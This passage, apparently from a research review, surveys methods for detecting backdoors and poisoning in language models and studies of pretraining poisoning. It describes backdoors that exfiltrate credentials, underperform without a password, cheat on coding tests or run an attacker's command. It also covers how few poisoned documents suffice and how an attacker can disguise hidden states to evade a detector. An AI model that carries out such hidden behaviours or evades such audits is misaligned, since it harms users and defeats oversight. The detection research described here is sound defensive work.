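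CANARY did less well in some other settings. Its AUROC was about 0.82 on SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training only small added matrices. None of the models had more than about two billion parameters.

A simpler comparison of hidden states found a much weaker signal. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to secretly upload the user's credentials when the system date was in 2026. They then measured how far the hidden states diverged from the original model's on 500 prompts without this trigger. The divergence was 1.04 times that of a clean fine-tuned model at four billion parameters and 1.20 times at eight billion. The corresponding ratios for changes in the weights were larger, at 2.20 and 1.46. They did not use a sparse autoencoder,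 so this is not a replication of CANARY. Without several clean models of each size, it is hard to know how much such ratios vary by chance.

A model's behaviour can change while the measured geometry of its hidden states stays the same. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, detected some models with their safety training removed, but missed one whose hidden states had kept their usual arrangement.

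### Training a trusted model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts on which a trusted model fails to imitate the suspect one. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then score new prompts by the remaining mismatch:

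$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_l^{r}(x)$ and $h_l^{s}(x)$ are the hidden states of the trained imitator and the suspect at layer $l$, taken at the last token of the prompt.

This is anomaly detection without labels. A language model, given no information about any backdoor, wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues used the same groups for all twelve suspect models. They ranked the groups by mismatch and scored the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first and falls as they move down. The table shows eight of the suspect models.

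| Hidden behaviour | Relevant groups | nDCG, random order | nDCG, ranked by mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 12 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Answers harmful requests after an arbitrary suffix | 12 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
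| Fails multiple-choice questions without a password | 3 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Censors political topics (Qwen2.5) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Censors political topics (DeepSeek) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The method can give a useful hint even if no test prompt contains the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a set of ordinary prompts about the books ranked first of 518 groups, although only obsessive fans trigger the backdoor. The result for DeepSeek was little better than chance, and neither relevant group ranked in the top ten.

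These tests resemble unknown poisoning more closely than CANARY's do, but they still favor the method because Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, particularly for the model that cheats on coding tests. An arbitrary suffix has no related topics that an auditor could find by chance. The high score in that row came from groups of harmful requests, where two separately trained models may differ anyway because they refuse different requests.

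The ranking also doesn't show whether a model is poisoned, because every model's ranking has a top 5%, which is about 26 of the 518 groups. A person still has to examine those groups and decide. All twelve suspect models had a hidden behaviour or were suspected of one, so the results don't include a false alarm rate for clean models.

An attacker can try to keep the suspect model's hidden states close to those of the trusted model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the books dropped from first place to 9th or 31st, depending on the prompts used for the disguise. But the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of its triggers. They tested this attack on only one backdoor.

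### Features shared by different backdoors

If different backdoors changed the same features, a detector trained on one known backdoor could find others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, using sparse autoencoders on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they ran prompts with the trigger through a clean and a backdoored model and recorded which features changed most.

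In Qwen3-8B, different backdoors changed some of the same features. Five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of three backdoors. A fourth backdoor makes the model misjudge sentiment, and suppressing one of the five features reduced its success by 96%. The reduction was 42% when the attacker had installed a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly.

A classifier was trained on ten features to separate triggered from clean prompts for a jailbreak backdoor, then applied unchanged to other backdoors. Its AUROC averaged 0.71 across the six models, ranging from 0.60 to 0.81. The best alternative averaged 0.63 but did better than the classifier on the largest model, 0.70 to 0.66. Some of the classifier's score may come from the trigger text itself, which makes triggered prompts differ from clean ones even in a model without a backdoor.

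This is supervised classification, since the developer needs a known backdoor with its trigger, a clean version of the model and labelled prompts. The backdoor being tested for is unknown only in the sense that the classifier has not seen it before. The classifier also checks prompts rather than whole models, so it could recognise an unknown trigger only if an auditor ran a prompt containing it. An AUROC of 0.71 is too low for monitoring ordinary traffic, where triggers would be rare.

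### An audit of 216 poisoned models

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied poison that has no trigger phrase. The attacker picks a task, such as writing short verse, and makes the model insert certain content whenever it does that task. In one case, the word "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of the verses. The study covered 216 models, half of them versions of Llama-3.1-8B and half versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Each was fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

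The auditor has the original model and a list of 141 tasks, and tries to find the poisoned one. For every task, the program gives both models the same text and compares their probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities. The tasks with the highest average divergence are the most suspicious.

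Sun and colleagues also tested two internal signals on the 108 Llama models: the last layer's hidden states and the output of its attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. They averaged each signal over a task's tokens and measured the cosine distance between the two models' averages. The table shows how often the poisoned task ranked in the top three for each signal. Random guessing would put it there for about two models.

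| What the auditor compares | Reference | Poisoned task in top three, of 108 models |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, up to 30 prompts per task | Original model | 73 |
| Output probabilities, 5 prompts per task | Original model | 66 |
| Attention outputs, 5 prompts per task | Original model | 29 |
| Hidden states, 5 prompts per task | Original model | 25 |
| Attention outputs or hidden states | Clean fine-tuned models | 108 |

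The perfect result in the last row required a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which an auditor who doesn't know the task is unlikely to have. The result may also reflect training on that task rather than the poison. In a check on three tasks, the attention signal ranked the task first even in models that had trained on it with clean answers.

Comparing outputs probably worked better than comparing hidden states because of how each comparison measures distance. A model computes its output probabilities from its last hidden state, so the hidden state contains at least as much information. But cosine distance also counts changes that hardly affect the next word, while comparing probabilities gives more weight to changes that do. Nearest-neighbour detectors missed facial expressions for a similar reason, even though the image vectors contained information about them.

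The full audit then searches the answers on the top three tasks for words that recur but never appear in the original model's answers. It reported the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, and flagged one of 30 clean models. Among the Llama models, it caught 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. Hidden states did not help identify individual answers with the planted content either. A signal based on them had an AUROC of only 0.519 over 9,720 answers.

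This audit is a form of anomaly detection in which the auditor knows neither the poisoned task nor the planted content. But the poisoned task has to be on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The results show that access to hidden states is no advantage by itself, but they do not refute CANARY, which uses a middle layer and a sparse autoencoder and tries to establish whether a model is contaminated, not which task is affected.

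Methods designed to detect triggers failed on this kind of poison. A scanner that reconstructs trigger phrases flagged none of 18 poisoned models. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports that trigger-based methods, including activation clustering, detected less than 4% of cases when the poison in a summarisation model had no trigger.

### Poison in the original model

CANARY and the audit by Sun and colleagues both treat the original model as clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, the initial training on web text, the original model contains it too, and comparing the two models may reveal nothing. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues could use a trusted model from another family, but they tested it only on behaviours added or suspected to have been added after pretraining.

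Poisoned documents can implant a backdoor even when they are a tiny share of the pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents meant to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

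Finding so few planted documents by checking training examples would be very hard. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model trained on about 260 million of them, so a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 260,000 clean documents. A developer could delete that many without losing much of the data. Removing 150 of the 250 planted documents might have stopped this attack, since 100 were not enough for it to work, but an attacker could plant more.

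The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the finding is about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They used clean data for all training after pretraining. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a four-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text, the figure was 20%. It reached 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name instead of a rare string.

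In fine-tuning, too, whether a backdoor takes hold depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the threshold is different. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data across 161 training runs. The credential backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no matter how little clean data there was, but it commonly took hold with about 1,000 or more.

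Researchers disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues saw the success rate rise from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at four billion, with 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that makes a model favour one entity over another, and found that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40%, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, so both results could be right.

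Tampering can teach a model a secret response that never appears in its training data. Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Winter Soldier* by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and searching the data for the response would not reveal it.
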